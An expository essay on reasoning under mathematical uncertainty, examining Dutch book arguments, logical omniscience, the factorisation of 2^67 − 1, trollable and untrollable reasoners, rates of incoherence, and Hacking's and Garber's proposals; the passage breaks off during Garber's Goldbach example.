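# What Good Reasoning About Unproved Mathematics Consists In, If Not Immunity to Losing Bets

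## The question and the betting argument behind it

Mathematical uncertainty, which many authors call logical uncertainty, is uncertainty about statements that the axioms of mathematics settle or could settle. One example is uncertainty about the digit at place 10^100 in the decimal expansion of π. The definition of π fixes that digit, but nobody has the computing power to find out what it is. Yuan (2016) points out in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* that most people who consider the question will give each of the ten possible digits a probability of about 1/10, although nothing about the digit is random.

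Mathematicians make judgements like this whenever they call an unproved conjecture likely or doubtful. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) ask, "what characterizes good reasoning under mathematical uncertainty, if not immunity to making bad bets?" The last phrase alludes to a standard defence of probability theory, which holds that anyone whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability will find acceptable a set of bets that loses money however things turn out. By this standard, everyone's degrees of belief about mathematics are faulty.

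Demski and Garrabrant, two researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, came to the question from the theory of artificial agents. Their essay surveys the obstacles to describing good reasoning in an agent that is part of the world it reasons about, and therefore smaller than that world. In the usual Bayesian model of learning, the reasoner assigns probabilities to a large collection of hypotheses and moves probability away from the ones that observations count against. The model assumes that the reasoner knows all the consequences of its beliefs, including what each hypothesis predicts. But an agent could have the true physics of its universe in memory and still be unable to calculate most of what follows from it, so it would not know how strongly any given observation supports that physics.

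Demski and Garrabrant compare probability to a pair of scales, with possible worlds as the weights, and logic to a tree that grows endlessly from the axioms. A hypothesis is hard to weigh when many of its logical consequences have not yet been worked out. One could give some probability to both the truth and the falsity of a statement until a proof rules one out, but they report that the resulting beliefs oscillate forever and never become useful. They observe that human mathematicians do not seem to have much trouble with this.

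### Credences and fair prices

A credence is a degree of belief in a statement, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. The betting argument uses credences to set fair prices for bets. For someone with credence 0.6 in a statement A, the fair price of a ticket that pays 1.00 if A is true and nothing if A is false is the expected payout, 0.6 × 1.00 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.60. Pettigrew (2020), in *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, says that a person who is 70% confident of rain tomorrow should be ready to pay any amount under $7 for a ticket worth $10 if it rains.

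The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* lists three laws of probability. Every credence lies between 0 and 1, every logical truth has credence 1, and if two statements exclude each other, the credence in "one or the other" is the sum of the credences in each. Anyone's credences in A and not-A must therefore add up to 1, because "A or not-A" is a logical truth and A and not-A exclude each other.

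Now suppose someone has credence 0.6 in A and also 0.6 in not-A. This person values a ticket on A at 0.60 and a ticket on not-A at 0.60, so a bookmaker sells them both for 1.20. Exactly one ticket pays, so the buyer collects 1.00 and loses 0.20 whether A is true or false. With credences of 0.4 and 0.4, the person also loses 0.20, because the bookmaker buys both tickets from them for 0.80 and collects 1.00 on the winning one. The bettor could find the problem without help by adding the two prices, and would not need to know anything about A, which might concern the weather or the zeros of some function.

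Such a set of bets is called a Dutch book. Each bet is fair by the bettor's own credences, but together the bets lose money in every logically possible case. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti introduced the argument in the 1920s and 1930s. It is supported by a theorem that if a person's betting prices violate any of the three laws, somebody can construct a Dutch book against that person. In 1955 Lehman and Kemeny independently proved the converse, that no Dutch book can be constructed against someone whose prices obey the laws. Credences are called coherent if they obey the laws of probability, including the law that every logical truth has credence 1.

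The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that an incoherent person can avoid ruin by declining to gamble. So the objection to incoherence has to be that being open to a guaranteed loss is already a defect, even if the person never bets.

### A ticket on 2^67 − 1

Here is a different bet. A ticket costs 0.60 and pays 1.00 if 2^67 − 1 is prime, that is, if no whole number divides it except 1 and itself. The buyer has credence 0.6 that the number is prime and 0.4 that it is composite (not prime). These add up to 1, so the trick with the pair of tickets fails. Unfortunately for the buyer,

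2^67 − 1 = 147,573,952,589,676,412,927 = 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287.

The number is not prime in any logically possible case, so the ticket never pays and the buyer always loses 0.60. This one ticket is therefore a Dutch book by itself.

For centuries, nobody had the knowledge needed to see the loss. In 1644 the French friar Marin Mersenne included 67 in a published list of exponents that he thought gave primes. According to Corry, in *Hunting Prime Numbers*, no one caught any mistake in that list until 1883. A person who paid 0.60 for the ticket in 1850 on Mersenne's authority had at least some reason for the price. Later, Édouard Lucas, who had found a way to test such numbers for primality without searching for their factors, announced that his calculations indicated that 2^67 − 1 and 2^89 − 1 were both composite. This was good but fallible evidence. Corry finds Lucas's various statements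 about 2^67 − 1 unclear and even contradictory, and Lucas was wrong about 2^89 − 1, which a railroad employee named R. E. Powers showed to be prime in 1911. A reader of Lucas in the 1890s could reasonably have had a low credence that 2^67 − 1 was prime. Coherence required a credence of 0, but that would have been hard to defend.

The factors themselves come from Cole (1903), in *On the Factoring of Large Numbers*, and the paper is a nice record of someone reasoning before the answer is in. Cole's method builds a table of "quadratic remainders" of the number under study. If repeated attempts fail to break the table down into single primes, there is, Cole writes, "a strong presumption amounting almost to certainty" that the number is composite. His table for 2^67 − 1, together with Lucas's announcement, convinced him that the number had exactly two prime factors, neither of which he knew. He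 sifted the first sixteen million natural numbers without result, changed his approach, and found both. (The often repeated story that this took him "three years of Sundays" has a single source, whom Corry does not much trust.)

Anyone can now confirm the factorisation with a page of long multiplication. So a person who has the factors, or who has correctly carried out a primality test like Lucas's, can see the loss on the ticket. To other people the ticket looks like an ordinary gamble.

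### From coherence to omniscience

The trouble extends from this one number to every theorem. Suppose a person is certain of the axioms, and a statement S follows from them. Write T for the axioms that the proof of S uses. Then "T is false or S is true" is a logical truth, so coherence assigns it credence 1. The credence in an "or" statement can never exceed the sum of the credences in its two parts, and the credence that T is false is 0. Therefore

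1 ≤ 0 + (credence in S),

and the credence in S has to be 1. The length of the proof plays no part in this derivation, and neither does the question whether anybody has found the proof. Coherence about mathematics thus demands logical omniscience, which means knowing every logical consequence of what one accepts.

A coherent reasoner can still be uncertain about some mathematics. Yuan cites a theorem, probably due to Haim Gaifman, about coherent credences that treat the axioms as certain. Such credences always correspond to a probability distribution over "models", the structures in which the axioms hold, and the credence in a statement is the chance that it is true in a model drawn from that distribution. Theorems are true in every model, so their credence is 1. The reasoner can therefore be uncertain about statements the axioms don't decide, but not about a digit of π, which is the kind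 of uncertainty one would want.

More computing power would not make a reasoner's credences coherent either. Demski and Garrabrant appeal to Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, which implies that no program can extend a sufficiently rich set of axioms into a consistent verdict on every statement. Likewise, no computable assignment of credences agrees with all the consequences of such a theory, so although coherent credences exist, no machine could compute them.

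### The argument in steps

Demski and Garrabrant compress their reasoning into a few sentences. Spelled out, it runs:

1. Good reasoning under uncertainty consists in immunity to Dutch books.
2. Immunity to Dutch books about mathematics requires logical omniscience.
3. No mathematician is logically omniscient.
4. Mathematicians nevertheless reason well about statements they cannot yet prove.
5. So their good reasoning does not consist in immunity to Dutch books.

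The first three claims imply that no mathematician reasons well, which contradicts the fourth. The claim to reject is that good reasoning consists in immunity to losing bets.

The derivation above supports the link between immunity and omniscience, and nobody will dispute that mathematicians fall short of omniscience. The claim that they reason well has much less support. Demski and Garrabrant offer little more than the remark that mathematicians do not *seem* to struggle. Yuan treats it as a familiar fact that mathematicians have views about how likely conjectures are, including the Riemann hypothesis (then still open), and about more ordinary matters, such as whether some enormous number N is prime. A reasonable guess at the probability that N is prime, before trying any division, is 1/ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm. For 2^67 − 1 the formula gives about 1 in 46, which is a far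 better credence than 0.6 and requires no factoring.

*The Existential Risk of Math Errors* reports that serious mistakes in accepted proofs are fairly common, but that flawed proofs of true claims seem much more common than false claims. If so, mathematicians' sense of what is true must draw on something besides the proofs they write down. However, the essay describes its evidence as anecdotal, and the track record of conjectures is a better test.

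Credence 0.6 that 2^67 − 1 is prime guarantees a loss, and so does credence 1/46. Every mathematician fails the test of avoiding guaranteed losses, so the test cannot separate the careful estimate from the careless one. Yet according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, credences short of 1 in a logical truth are not all rationally on a par. The person with credence 0.6 in both A and not-A has still made a mistake, and the Dutch book correctly identifies it. A good answer to Demski and Garrabrant's question ought to count this as a mistake while also explaining why 1/46 is better than 0.6 in the prime example. It might even do so with some weaker kind of immunity to losing bets, since the argument only shows that mathematicians lack complete immunity.

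### Where the answers break in

Some philosophers dispute the first step, denying that a guaranteed loss always reveals bad reasoning. Perhaps it does so only when the bettor could have foreseen the loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that if "sure loss" means foreseeable loss, a person can give positive credence to a necessary falsehood without facing a sure loss, as long as nobody yet knows that it is false.

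Others keep the ideal of immunity but change its terms so that achieving it doesn't require omniscience. In 1967 Ian Hacking proposed that a set of bets shows a person to be irrational only if it loses in every case that person has not yet ruled out, a proposal Pettigrew develops. The buyer in 1850 had not yet ruled out a world in which 2^67 − 1 is prime. Demski and Garrabrant themselves mention, as "one answer", admitting only bets that a bettor can find quickly, which is one of the ideas behind a theory called logical induction.

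Another option is to keep omniscience as a requirement of ideal rationality, a position Pettigrew cites Declan Smithies as defending. The fourth step is then the one in doubt, because on this view mathematicians do not, strictly speaking, reason as they ideally should. To praise their reasoning is to say that it comes close to the ideal, in some sense that still needs defining.

The remaining proposals accept the conclusion and base the merits of mathematical judgement on something other than betting: the way mathematicians weigh analogies and verified instances, the idea that striking patterns probably have reasons behind them, rough calculations that treat unknown relations as if they averaged out, or the accuracy of the credences themselves. However, the best-known argument from accuracy leads to the same conclusion as the betting argument. Pettigrew explains that if a person's credence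 in a logical truth is less than 1, some other set of credences is closer to the truth in every logically possible case. An accuracy standard that improves on immunity to losing bets must therefore measure how close a reasoner's credences come to the truth on the statements the reasoner actually has to judge, without requiring that no other credences could be sure to come closer.

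## Whether a certain loss is a fault in someone who lacks the proof

It would be harsh to blame a mathematician for not being completely immune to Dutch books when, as Demski and Garrabrant point out, no machine could be either. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) prove this impossibility for credences about arithmetic in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*.

### Why no program is coherent about arithmetic

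The proof concerns Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. Suppose a program could calculate the credence of any arithmetical sentence to as many decimal places as anyone wanted. Suppose also that these credences obey the laws of probability and that every theorem of Peano arithmetic has credence 1. Then the program could also do the following:

1. List all the sentences of arithmetic in some order: S₁, S₂, S₃ and so on.
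2. The credences in S₁ and not-S₁ add up to 1, so at least one of them is above 0. Calculate both to more and more decimal places until one is visibly above 0, and accept that sentence.
3. Let C stand for everything accepted so far. The credence in C is the sum of the credences in "C and S₂" and "C and not-S₂", so again at least one is above 0. Calculate until one of them shows it, and accept S₂ or not-S₂ accordingly.
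4. Carry on down the list in the same way.

This procedure eventually decides every sentence, and its decisions never conflict with the axioms. Any conflict would involve only finitely many accepted sentences. Peano arithmetic would refute their combination, giving it credence 0, but the procedure accepts only combinations with credence above 0. The program would therefore have computed a complete consistent extension of arithmetic, meaning a consistent set of sentences that includes the axioms and leaves no sentence undecided.

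By the Gödel–Rosser theorem, no program can answer yes or no to every sentence without rejecting a theorem or accepting something that the axioms refute. For any program that answers every sentence, one can construct a sentence G that is true exactly when the program answers no to G. If the program answers no, anyone can turn the record of its calculation into a proof of G, so the program has rejected a theorem. If it answers yes, the record can be turned into a proof of not-G, so the program has accepted a sentence that the axioms refute.

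Mercier and colleagues achieve something weaker by constructing coherent credences that a program can approach in the limit. For each sentence, the program prints an endless series of estimates that converge to the right value. *Inductive Coherence* (2016) adopts this kind of convergence as its goal, since nobody can demand full coherence from the estimates at each stage. But a person watching the estimates cannot tell how far off they are, or even whether they are too high or too low. Mercier and colleagues remark that, for finite beings, a near miss here is no better than a large one.

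### Learning theorems one at a time

An unreachable ideal can still be a good guide if a reasoner gets steadily closer to it. The obvious plan is to start with computable credences that respect simple logic but include little arithmetic, and to condition on each theorem as somebody proves it. Conditioning on T means discarding every possibility in which T is false and scaling up the probabilities of the rest so that they sum to 1.

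Demski and Garrabrant warned that credences revised in this way oscillate. *All Mathematicians are Trollable* gives a proof, which it credits mainly to Garrabrant. Let A be a statement with credence 1/2. There is always a theorem T whose credence, supposing A, is at most 1/2. We can find one by reusing the trick with G, this time letting G be true exactly when the program's credence in G, supposing A, is at most 1/2. Either G or not-G is then such a theorem. If the credence in T, supposing A, is exactly 1/2, the reasoner has credence 0.25 in "A and T", 0.25 in "A and not-T", and 0.50 in not-A.

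Now somebody proves "if A, then T", which is a theorem because T is. This rules out "A and not-T", leaving 0.25 for A against 0.50 for not-A, so the credence in A drops from 1/2 to 1/3. Another theorem chosen in the same way brings it down to 1/5 or less, and after seven such theorems it is below 1/100. The same method applied to not-A drives the credence in A back up. If A is undecidable, the swings can go on forever. If A has a proof, the person choosing the theorems can still make the credence swing as widely as they like until someone finds that proof.

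Nobody has told the reasoner anything false. The damage comes from learning "if A, then T" while still doubting T, since someone who already knew T would have learned nothing from it. The essay compares this with the Banach–Tarski paradox. The axiom of choice implies that one can divide a solid ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them into two balls of the original size, and hearing this may lower someone's credence in the axiom. That seems fair, because the strange consequence has no proof without the axiom, whereas T in the constructed case was provable all along.

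The essay reports one response from a discussion, that the reasoner ignores where the theorems come from. A person who sees balls from a pit should draw a different conclusion if someone picks them at random than if someone picks only the red ones. Sam Eisenstat later found credences that resist the manipulation. *An Untrollable Mathematician* describes how he draws sentences at random, one after another, and rejects any that contradicts the earlier ones by propositional logic (the logic of "and", "or" and "not"). The initial credence in a sentence is the chance that it appears somewhere in the sequence. With a suitable way of updating, these credences converge to coherent ones. So a computable reasoner need not oscillate, though one who simply conditions on whatever theorem turns up may.

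A reasoner's credences can converge to the wrong values. MIRI's *New report* (2014) announces a result that Will Sawin and Abram Demski wrote up in July 2013. It concerns statements of the form "every number has property R", where a finite calculation can check each number. One example is Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. It seems reasonable that a reasoner who sees more and more cases of a true statement like this should approach credence 1 in it. Sawin and Demski proved that if a computable reasoner does so, and satisfies some plausible coherence conditions, its credences in certain short truths of the form "for every n there is an m such that ..." will end up arbitrarily low. The conjecture that there are infinitely many twin primes has this more complicated form.

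Another self-referential sentence shows how this can happen. Let H be true exactly when the reasoner's credence in H is below 1/100 at arbitrarily late times. Suppose H is false. Then after some time t the credence in H never drops below 1/100. One can check this claim case by case by running the reasoner's program, so the reasoner's credence in the claim approaches 1. But the claim contradicts H, so the credence in H must approach 0 and eventually drop below 1/100, which contradicts the supposition. H is therefore true, and the reasoner's credence in it settles at 1/100 or lower.

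H is a contrived sentence, and the theorem gives no reason to expect trouble with twin primes in particular. But it does mean that combining a reasonable way of learning from instances with coherence in the limit leads to confident error somewhere, which is a reason to look harder at the argument for making coherence the standard.

### Savage and the remote digit of π

*Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)* (Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, 2019) starts from a practical objection that the statistician Leonard Savage raised in 1967. A person who has to risk money on a remote digit of π can comply with the theory only by computing the digit, which Savage observed "would really be wasteful if the cost of computation were more than the prize".

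Suppose a ticket pays $10 if the digit is 7, and computing the digit costs $50. Knowing the digit cannot be worth more than $10, so a sensible person values the ticket at about $1 and does not compute the digit. Under the theory, this person is at fault, but someone who spent $50 to avoid losing $1 is not. Savage wondered whether the theory could be amended to allow for the cost of thinking. He was inclined to believe that the attempt would end in paradox, but he could not show it.

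Seidenfeld and colleagues use the sixth decimal digit of π, which is 2, to explain why the theory is so strict here. A coherent reasoner's expectation of a quantity is an average over the possible states of the world, and this digit is 2 in all of them. Somebody who doesn't know the digit and spreads credence evenly over 0 to 9 expects 4.5, which is incoherent, as is any expectation other than 2. The theory applies the same standard to the digit at place 10^100.

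Savage's case shows that accepting a sure loss can be good money management, so any fault in doing so must be of some other kind.

### What the bookmaker knows

In the philosopher Alan Hajek's version of the betting argument, a person is equally willing to buy or sell a bet at its fair price. Real bettors often name one price for buying and a higher one for selling, and refuse to trade in between. This caution is sensible at a horse race but helps little in mathematics. With a ticket that pays 1.00 if a statement is true, buying at any price above 0 is a sure loss if the statement is refutable, and selling at any price below 1.00 is a sure loss if it is provable. To be completely safe, a person who lacks the proof must therefore offer 0 when buying and ask 1.00 when selling, whether the statement is the best-supported conjecture or the most far-fetched.

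The argument also assumes that the person will trade at these prices with anybody, which few people would do. When someone who has just finished a long calculation on 2^67 − 1 offers to sell a ticket on its being prime, the offer is itself evidence that the number is composite. A bettor who loses to a bookmaker with secret news from the stables is unlucky rather than irrational. The Dutch book was impressive because the bookmaker needed no such news. To profit from someone with credence 0.6 in both A and not-A, the bookmaker only has to look at the two prices. But the bookmaker needs some knowledge of whether 2^67 − 1 is prime to choose correctly between selling the ticket and buying it.

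This suggests testing whether a bookmaker who knows only what the bettor knows could be certain of winning. I think this test separates the two bets correctly when it is clear what the bettor knows, but often it isn't. Suppose someone has measured the short sides of a right triangle as 20 and 21 metres and has credence 0.6 that the long side is more than 30 metres. A bookmaker can work out that it is 29 metres using only the bettor's measurements and Pythagoras's theorem. It would be odd to call that inside information, but the factors of 2^67 − 1 also follow from things the bettor accepts, by a longer calculation.

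The line is not sharp in pure logic either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the law about logical truths is stated in a stronger and a weaker version. The weaker version requires credence 1 only in tautologies, the truths of propositional logic, so a credence of 0.6 that 2^67 − 1 is prime does not break it. But tautologies can be hard to recognise too. A reader's comment under *Dutch Books and Decision Theory*, an introduction on the forum LessWrong, describes n tickets, each on a statement of the form "p and not-q and r". Each ticket sells for 1 and pays n + 1 if its statement is true. Whoever sells all of them takes in n, and must pay out at least n + 1 if any of the statements is true. The sale is therefore a Dutch book against the seller exactly when "at least one of these statements is true" is a tautology. Determining whether it is a tautology is NP-hard, meaning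 at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. With 100 basic statements, a full truth table has about 10^30 rows.

Demski worked out which parts of the argument still hold when the bookmaker is as ignorant as the bettor. Both rely on the same search for contradictions, run for a limited time. If the search has found a contradiction in not-S, the credence in S must be 1. If it has found that two statements contradict each other, the credences in them must add up to the credence in "one or the other". A buyer in 1850 who had credence 0.6 that 2^67 − 1 was prime broke neither rule.

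Demski extends the argument to changes of credence over time, and concludes that a person should respond to a new result of the search by conditioning on it. This step requires the bookmaker to see results that the bettor hasn't yet seen, and Demski concedes that the main reason for allowing this is that it makes the argument work. The conclusion is also awkward, because conditioning made the credences oscillate. *All Mathematicians are Trollable* acknowledges that reasoners who condition on proofs are easier to manipulate, but that those who don't would want to change how they reason.

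### Bets that nobody settles

A bet on a conjecture pays only when someone finds a proof, which may never happen, whereas a bet on a horse race can be settled the same day. Demski points out that this removes half of the case for additivity, the law that credences in two mutually exclusive statements add up to the credence that one or the other is true.

Suppose the tickets in the first worked example now pay only on proof. One of the two people has credence 0.6 in A and 0.6 in not-A, and buys both tickets for 1.20 in total. The other has credence 0.4 in each and sells both for 0.80.

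| What happens | Buyer at 0.6 and 0.6 | Seller at 0.4 and 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Someone proves A | loses 0.20 | loses 0.20 |
| Someone proves not-A | loses 0.20 | loses 0.20 |
| Nobody proves either | loses 1.20 | gains 0.80 |

The buyer still loses in every case, but the seller no longer does. In general, for mutually exclusive A and B, the argument now supports only

credence in A + credence in B ≤ credence in "A or B".

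Demski calls such credences sub-additive, although mathematicians usually call this property superadditivity. The result removes one reason for insisting on coherence, but it does not count against coherence, because coherent credences have this property too.

Another possibility is to keep additivity and give up the classical law that "A or not-A" is always true, as intuitionistic logic does. Credences of 0.5 in A and 0.3 in not-A then add up to a credence of 0.8 in "A or not-A", which no longer has to be 1. However, Gil Sanchez, Gyenis and Wroński (2022), in *Nonclassical Probability, Convex Hulls, and Dutch Books*, doubt that the usual notions of bet and Dutch book are very useful outside classical logic. They discuss three logics that add the same third truth value to true and false. Someone who knew everything would have credence 0 in a statement with that value in one logic, 1 in another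 and 1/2 in the remaining one. A bookmaker would therefore have to decide what a bet on such a statement pays before offering it.

None of this helps the buyer of a ticket on 2^67 − 1, because a finite calculation settles whether any particular number is prime. But it is a reason to doubt that prices reveal credences. Nobody will ever compute the digit of π at place 10^100, so a ticket that pays only if someone proves the digit is 7 is worth nothing, even though a credence of 1/10 that it is 7 is sensible. Likewise, someone who is almost sure of a conjecture but expects no proof this century should pay very little for a ticket on it, because the price mostly reflects the prospects of a proof.

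### One thing at two prices

Defenders of the betting argument answer most of these complaints with a point that goes back to Ramsey. They say the Dutch book is a symptom of an underlying fault, which is that the person values the same thing in two ways. In their view, this is a fault even if nobody ever settles the bets, so the argument does not predict that the person will actually lose money. Tickets on A and not-A, held together, are worth exactly 1.00 whatever happens. A person with credence 0.6 in each values the pair at 1.20 when considering the tickets separately, and at 1.00 when considering them as a sure payment.

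The reply works well for some mistakes about mathematics. Someone might have credence 0.6 that 2^67 − 1 is prime and credence 0.02 that it has no divisors except 1 and itself. Anyone who knows what "prime" means can see that these are the same claim, so the person has set two different prices for the same bet.

The reply is harder to apply to the single ticket at 0.60. The ticket never pays, so it is worth the same as a blank piece of paper, for which the buyer would give nothing. In that sense the buyer does put two values on the same thing. But the ticket and the paper are equivalent only because of a factorisation that the buyer has never seen. Nobody would call a collector inconsistent for offering different sums for two sealed envelopes without knowing that they contain copies of the same print.

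One might try to excuse the buyer by tightening the definition of a Dutch book. Mahtani (2015), in *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency*, proposes that a set of bets shows incoherence only if it loses under every interpretation of the claims involved. The sentence "2^67 − 1 is prime" comes out true if "prime" means something else, so the ticket alone passes this test. But the buyer is also certain of the axioms. Let T be the axioms that the factorisation uses, and let S be the statement that the number is composite, in which the buyer has credence 0.4. An opponent sells the buyer a ticket on T for 1.00 and buys a ticket on S from the buyer for 0.40. Since S follows from T by logic alone, there are three possibilities:

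- If T and S are both true, the buyer collects 1.00 and pays out 1.00, and is down 0.60.
- If both are false, no money changes hands after the sale, and the buyer is again down 0.60.
- If T is false and S is true, the buyer pays out 1.00 and is down 1.60.

The buyer loses at least 0.60 under every interpretation, so the stricter definition gives no relief to anyone who is certain of the axioms.

Whether the loss is a fault seems to depend on how easily the person could have noticed the equivalence. A credence of 0.6 that 91 is prime is careless in anyone who can divide by 7, but the same credence about 2^67 − 1 was not careless in 1850, when finding the factors would have taken an enormous amount of work. Hacking's proposal to count only the possibilities a person has not yet ruled out is one way to build this into the definition. Another is to limit the opponent to strategies that a program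 can compute quickly, as *Logical Induction* (2016) does. With either change, one can still defend the Dutch book as a symptom without finding fault with everyone who lacks a proof.

### Measuring how incoherent someone is

Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane concede that uncertainty about mathematics is incoherent but deny that all incoherence is equally bad. If one person rounds coherent credences to ten decimal places and another rounds the same credences to two, both may be open to a Dutch book, but it would be strange to call them equally irrational.

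An opponent can double a guaranteed loss by doubling the stakes, so *Measures of incoherence* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 2002) measures the loss as a rate, dividing it by the size of the bets. For credences of 0.6 in A and 0.6 in not-A, with a ticket for 1.00 on each, the guaranteed loss is 0.20. Dividing by the total stake of 2.00 gives a rate of 0.1, and dividing by the larger of the two stakes gives 0.2. An opponent cannot get a higher rate with unequal stakes, and if one stake is at least one and a half times the other, there is no guaranteed loss.

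One can also divide the certain loss by the sum of the most that the person could lose on each bet. That sum is 0.60 + 0.60 = 1.20, so the rate is 0.20/1.20, or 1/6. If credences in mutually exclusive statements, one of which must be true, add up to q > 1, this rate is (q − 1)/q. Credences of 0.55 and 0.55 give q = 1.1 and a rate of 1/11. By any of these measures, the second person is less incoherent than the first.

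The choice of divisor matters a great deal for a single mathematical statement. The buyer of a ticket on 2^67 − 1 at 0.60 is sure to lose 0.60, which is also the most the buyer could lose, so the third measure gives a rate of 1. It gives the same rate to someone who pays 1/46. Dividing by the stake works better because it ranks the two buyers, which the plain Dutch book argument could not do. The rate becomes the distance between the credence and the truth value (1 for true, 0 for false), so it is 0.6 for the first buyer and about 0.02 for the second.

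The measure ranks them correctly only because the number is composite. For 2^89 − 1, which is prime, the rough formula 1/ln N gives a credence of about 1/62 and a rate of incoherence of 0.98, while someone who carelessly says 0.6 has a rate of only 0.4. Calculating the rate requires knowing whether the number is prime, so it can't help someone who is still deciding how confident to be.

Trying to keep the expected rate low is not a good policy either. Suppose a person has credence 1/46 that some number is prime. Their expected rate is about 0.043 if they announce 1/46, but about 0.022 if they announce 0. Announcing 0 gives the lowest expected rate for any credence below 1/2, and announcing 1 does so for any credence above it. A person who cared only about this measure would therefore announce 0 for every conjecture they thought unlikely and 1 for every conjecture they thought likely.

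The more useful part of the proposal concerns learning. Seidenfeld and colleagues consider a square inscribed in a circle. A random point in the circle falls inside the square with probability 2/π. A person who knows this but doesn't know the sixth decimal of π can start by spreading credence evenly over all values of that probability from 0 to 1. These credences are incoherent, since 2/π is a fixed number. The person then draws random points, counts how many land in the square, and conditions on the counts as though the starting credences were coherent. Seidenfeld and colleagues show that the credences almost surely converge to 2/π, and that the rate of incoherence, measured against the stake, falls to 0. In their illustration, 10^16 points are enough for a credence above 0.999 that the sixth decimal is 2.

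Here conditioning brings an incoherent reasoner closer to the truth because the points are random, so their errors fall in both directions and tend to cancel. An opponent who chose the theorems could make every error point the same way and push the reasoner's credences anywhere.

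## Consistency only as far as one has reasoned

The person who draws random points is incoherent at every stage but seems to be doing nothing wrong. Several philosophers would agree, because they hold that incoherence about mathematics is a fault only when it conflicts with something the person has worked out or could easily have worked out. On this view, good reasoning about unproved statements is coherence with one's own reasoning so far. These philosophers differ in how much reasoning they expect a person to have done.

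### Cases not yet ruled out

*Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability* (Hacking 1967) sets the weakest standard for a reasoner. It replaces logical possibility with "personal possibility", under which a case is possible for a person unless they know that it does not hold. The laws of probability then apply only where the person knows the relevant logical facts. If they know that a statement is a logical truth, they must have credence 1 in it. If they know that two statements exclude each other, their credence that one or the other is true must equal the sum of their credences in each.

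Consistency can be illustrated with three sentences. The first, A, is Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. The second, B, is the claim that every odd number above 5 is the sum of three primes. The third is "A entails B", which is true. Subtracting 3 from an odd number above 5 leaves an even number above 2. If A is true, this even number is the sum of two primes, so the original odd number is the sum of those two primes and 3.

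A person who has not noticed that A entails B, and has no proof of A or B, might have the credences in the middle column below. The right-hand column shows the person's credences after noticing the entailment and conditioning on "if A, then B".

| Case | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| A and not-B | 0.20 | 0 |
| not-A and B | 0.10 | 0.125 |
| not-A and not-B | 0.30 | 0.375 |
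| *Credence in A* | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| *Credence in B* | 0.50 | 0.625 |

Before the discovery, a bookmaker can sell this person a ticket on A for 0.60 and buy a ticket on B from them for 0.50, leaving them down 0.10. If A is true and B false, they collect 1.00 and pay out nothing, for a profit of 0.90. They have not ruled this case out, so by Hacking's standard the two trades reveal no fault. Once they notice that A entails B, they can rule out the profitable case, and they lose at least 0.10 in every remaining case, so keeping the old credences would be a mistake.

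Hacking's standard requires only that the credence in B be at least as high as the credence in A, so it allows more than one correction. The person could move the 0.20 from the excluded case, "A and not-B", to "A and B", ending with 0.60 in A and 0.70 in B. They could also move it to "not-A and not-B", ending with 0.40 in A and 0.50 in B.

A worse problem is that the standard demands little of someone who does not think. Skipper and Bjerring point out in *Bayesianism for non-ideal agents* that Hacking deliberately gave personal possibility no rules of inference. A person may know A, know "if A, then B", and still treat not-B as possible. A mathematician who has deduced almost nothing can therefore satisfy the standard with almost any credences, including a credence of 0.9 that 91 is prime if they have never tried dividing it by 7. Ellery Eells made the same complaint in 1985, objecting that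 nobody counts as irrational on this view until they are aware of their incoherence.

Hacking anticipated a similar objection and replied that we can still blame people for losing to a bookmaker who knows no more than they do. But a bookmaker who has done no more deduction than the lazy mathematician has not tried dividing by 7 either, so he cannot exploit the mathematician's failure to try it. Pettigrew develops Hacking's proposal using accuracy instead of bets, but he also starts from the cases a person has left open, so the same question arises about people who leave too many open.

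On a more recent view, due to Robbie Williams, the laws of probability range over whatever *might* be true from the person's own point of view. Dogramaci (2018), in *Solving the Problem of Logical Omniscience*, imagines a logic student who is certain of the premises of a proof, fully understands the proof, and still withholds certainty from the conclusion. The student breaks no rule, because they can always say that, for them, the conclusion might be false. Dogramaci suspects that nobody could ever break the rules, because we could redescribe every apparent violation as one more open possibility. Williams suggested in reply that a person may accept a particular logic, which would then limit what is possible for them. But then anyone who accepts classical logic and the axioms of arithmetic must be confident of Fermat's Last Theorem, with or without a proof.

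### Entailment as something to learn

Garber, in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, wanted a standard that had more structure and did not depend on the disputed notion of knowledge. The 1983 paper starts from a puzzle Clark Glymour had raised about physics. In 1915 Einstein argued for his theory of gravity by showing that it explained an anomaly in Mercury's orbit. Astronomers had known of the anomaly for more than half a century, so their credence in it was already 1, and conditioning on something certain changes nothing. Yet Einstein's argument surely gave them reason to be more confident in the theory.

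Garber argues that Einstein learned a logical fact, that the theory entails the anomaly. A coherent reasoner would have known this as soon as the theory was formulated. Bayesians therefore need an account of logical learning even to explain how evidence works in physics. Garber also thought it absurd to judge ignorance of logic more harshly than other ignorance. He writes that not knowing the smallest prime above one million should be no more irrational than not knowing how many volumes the Library of Congress holds.

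Garber's solution is to consider only the sentences that matter for the problem at hand and to include "A entails B" among them as a separate sentence with no internal structure. The possible cases are all the ways of making these basic sentences true or false. Since "A entails B" is false in some of them, a person can have any credence in it and still be coherent. To make the sentence behave like an entailment, Garber requires a credence of 0 that A and "A entails B" are both true while B is false. He proves that people who meet this condition can still be uncertain about almost every entailment.

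Two people, Ruth and Carl, both start with the credences from the Goldbach example, 0.60 in A and 0.50 in B. Each also has credence 0.40 that A entails B, but they spread that 0.40 differently.

| Cases in which A entails B | Ruth | Carl |
|---|---|---|
| A and B are both true | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| A is false and B is true | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| A and B are both false | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| *Total* | 0.40 | 0.40 |

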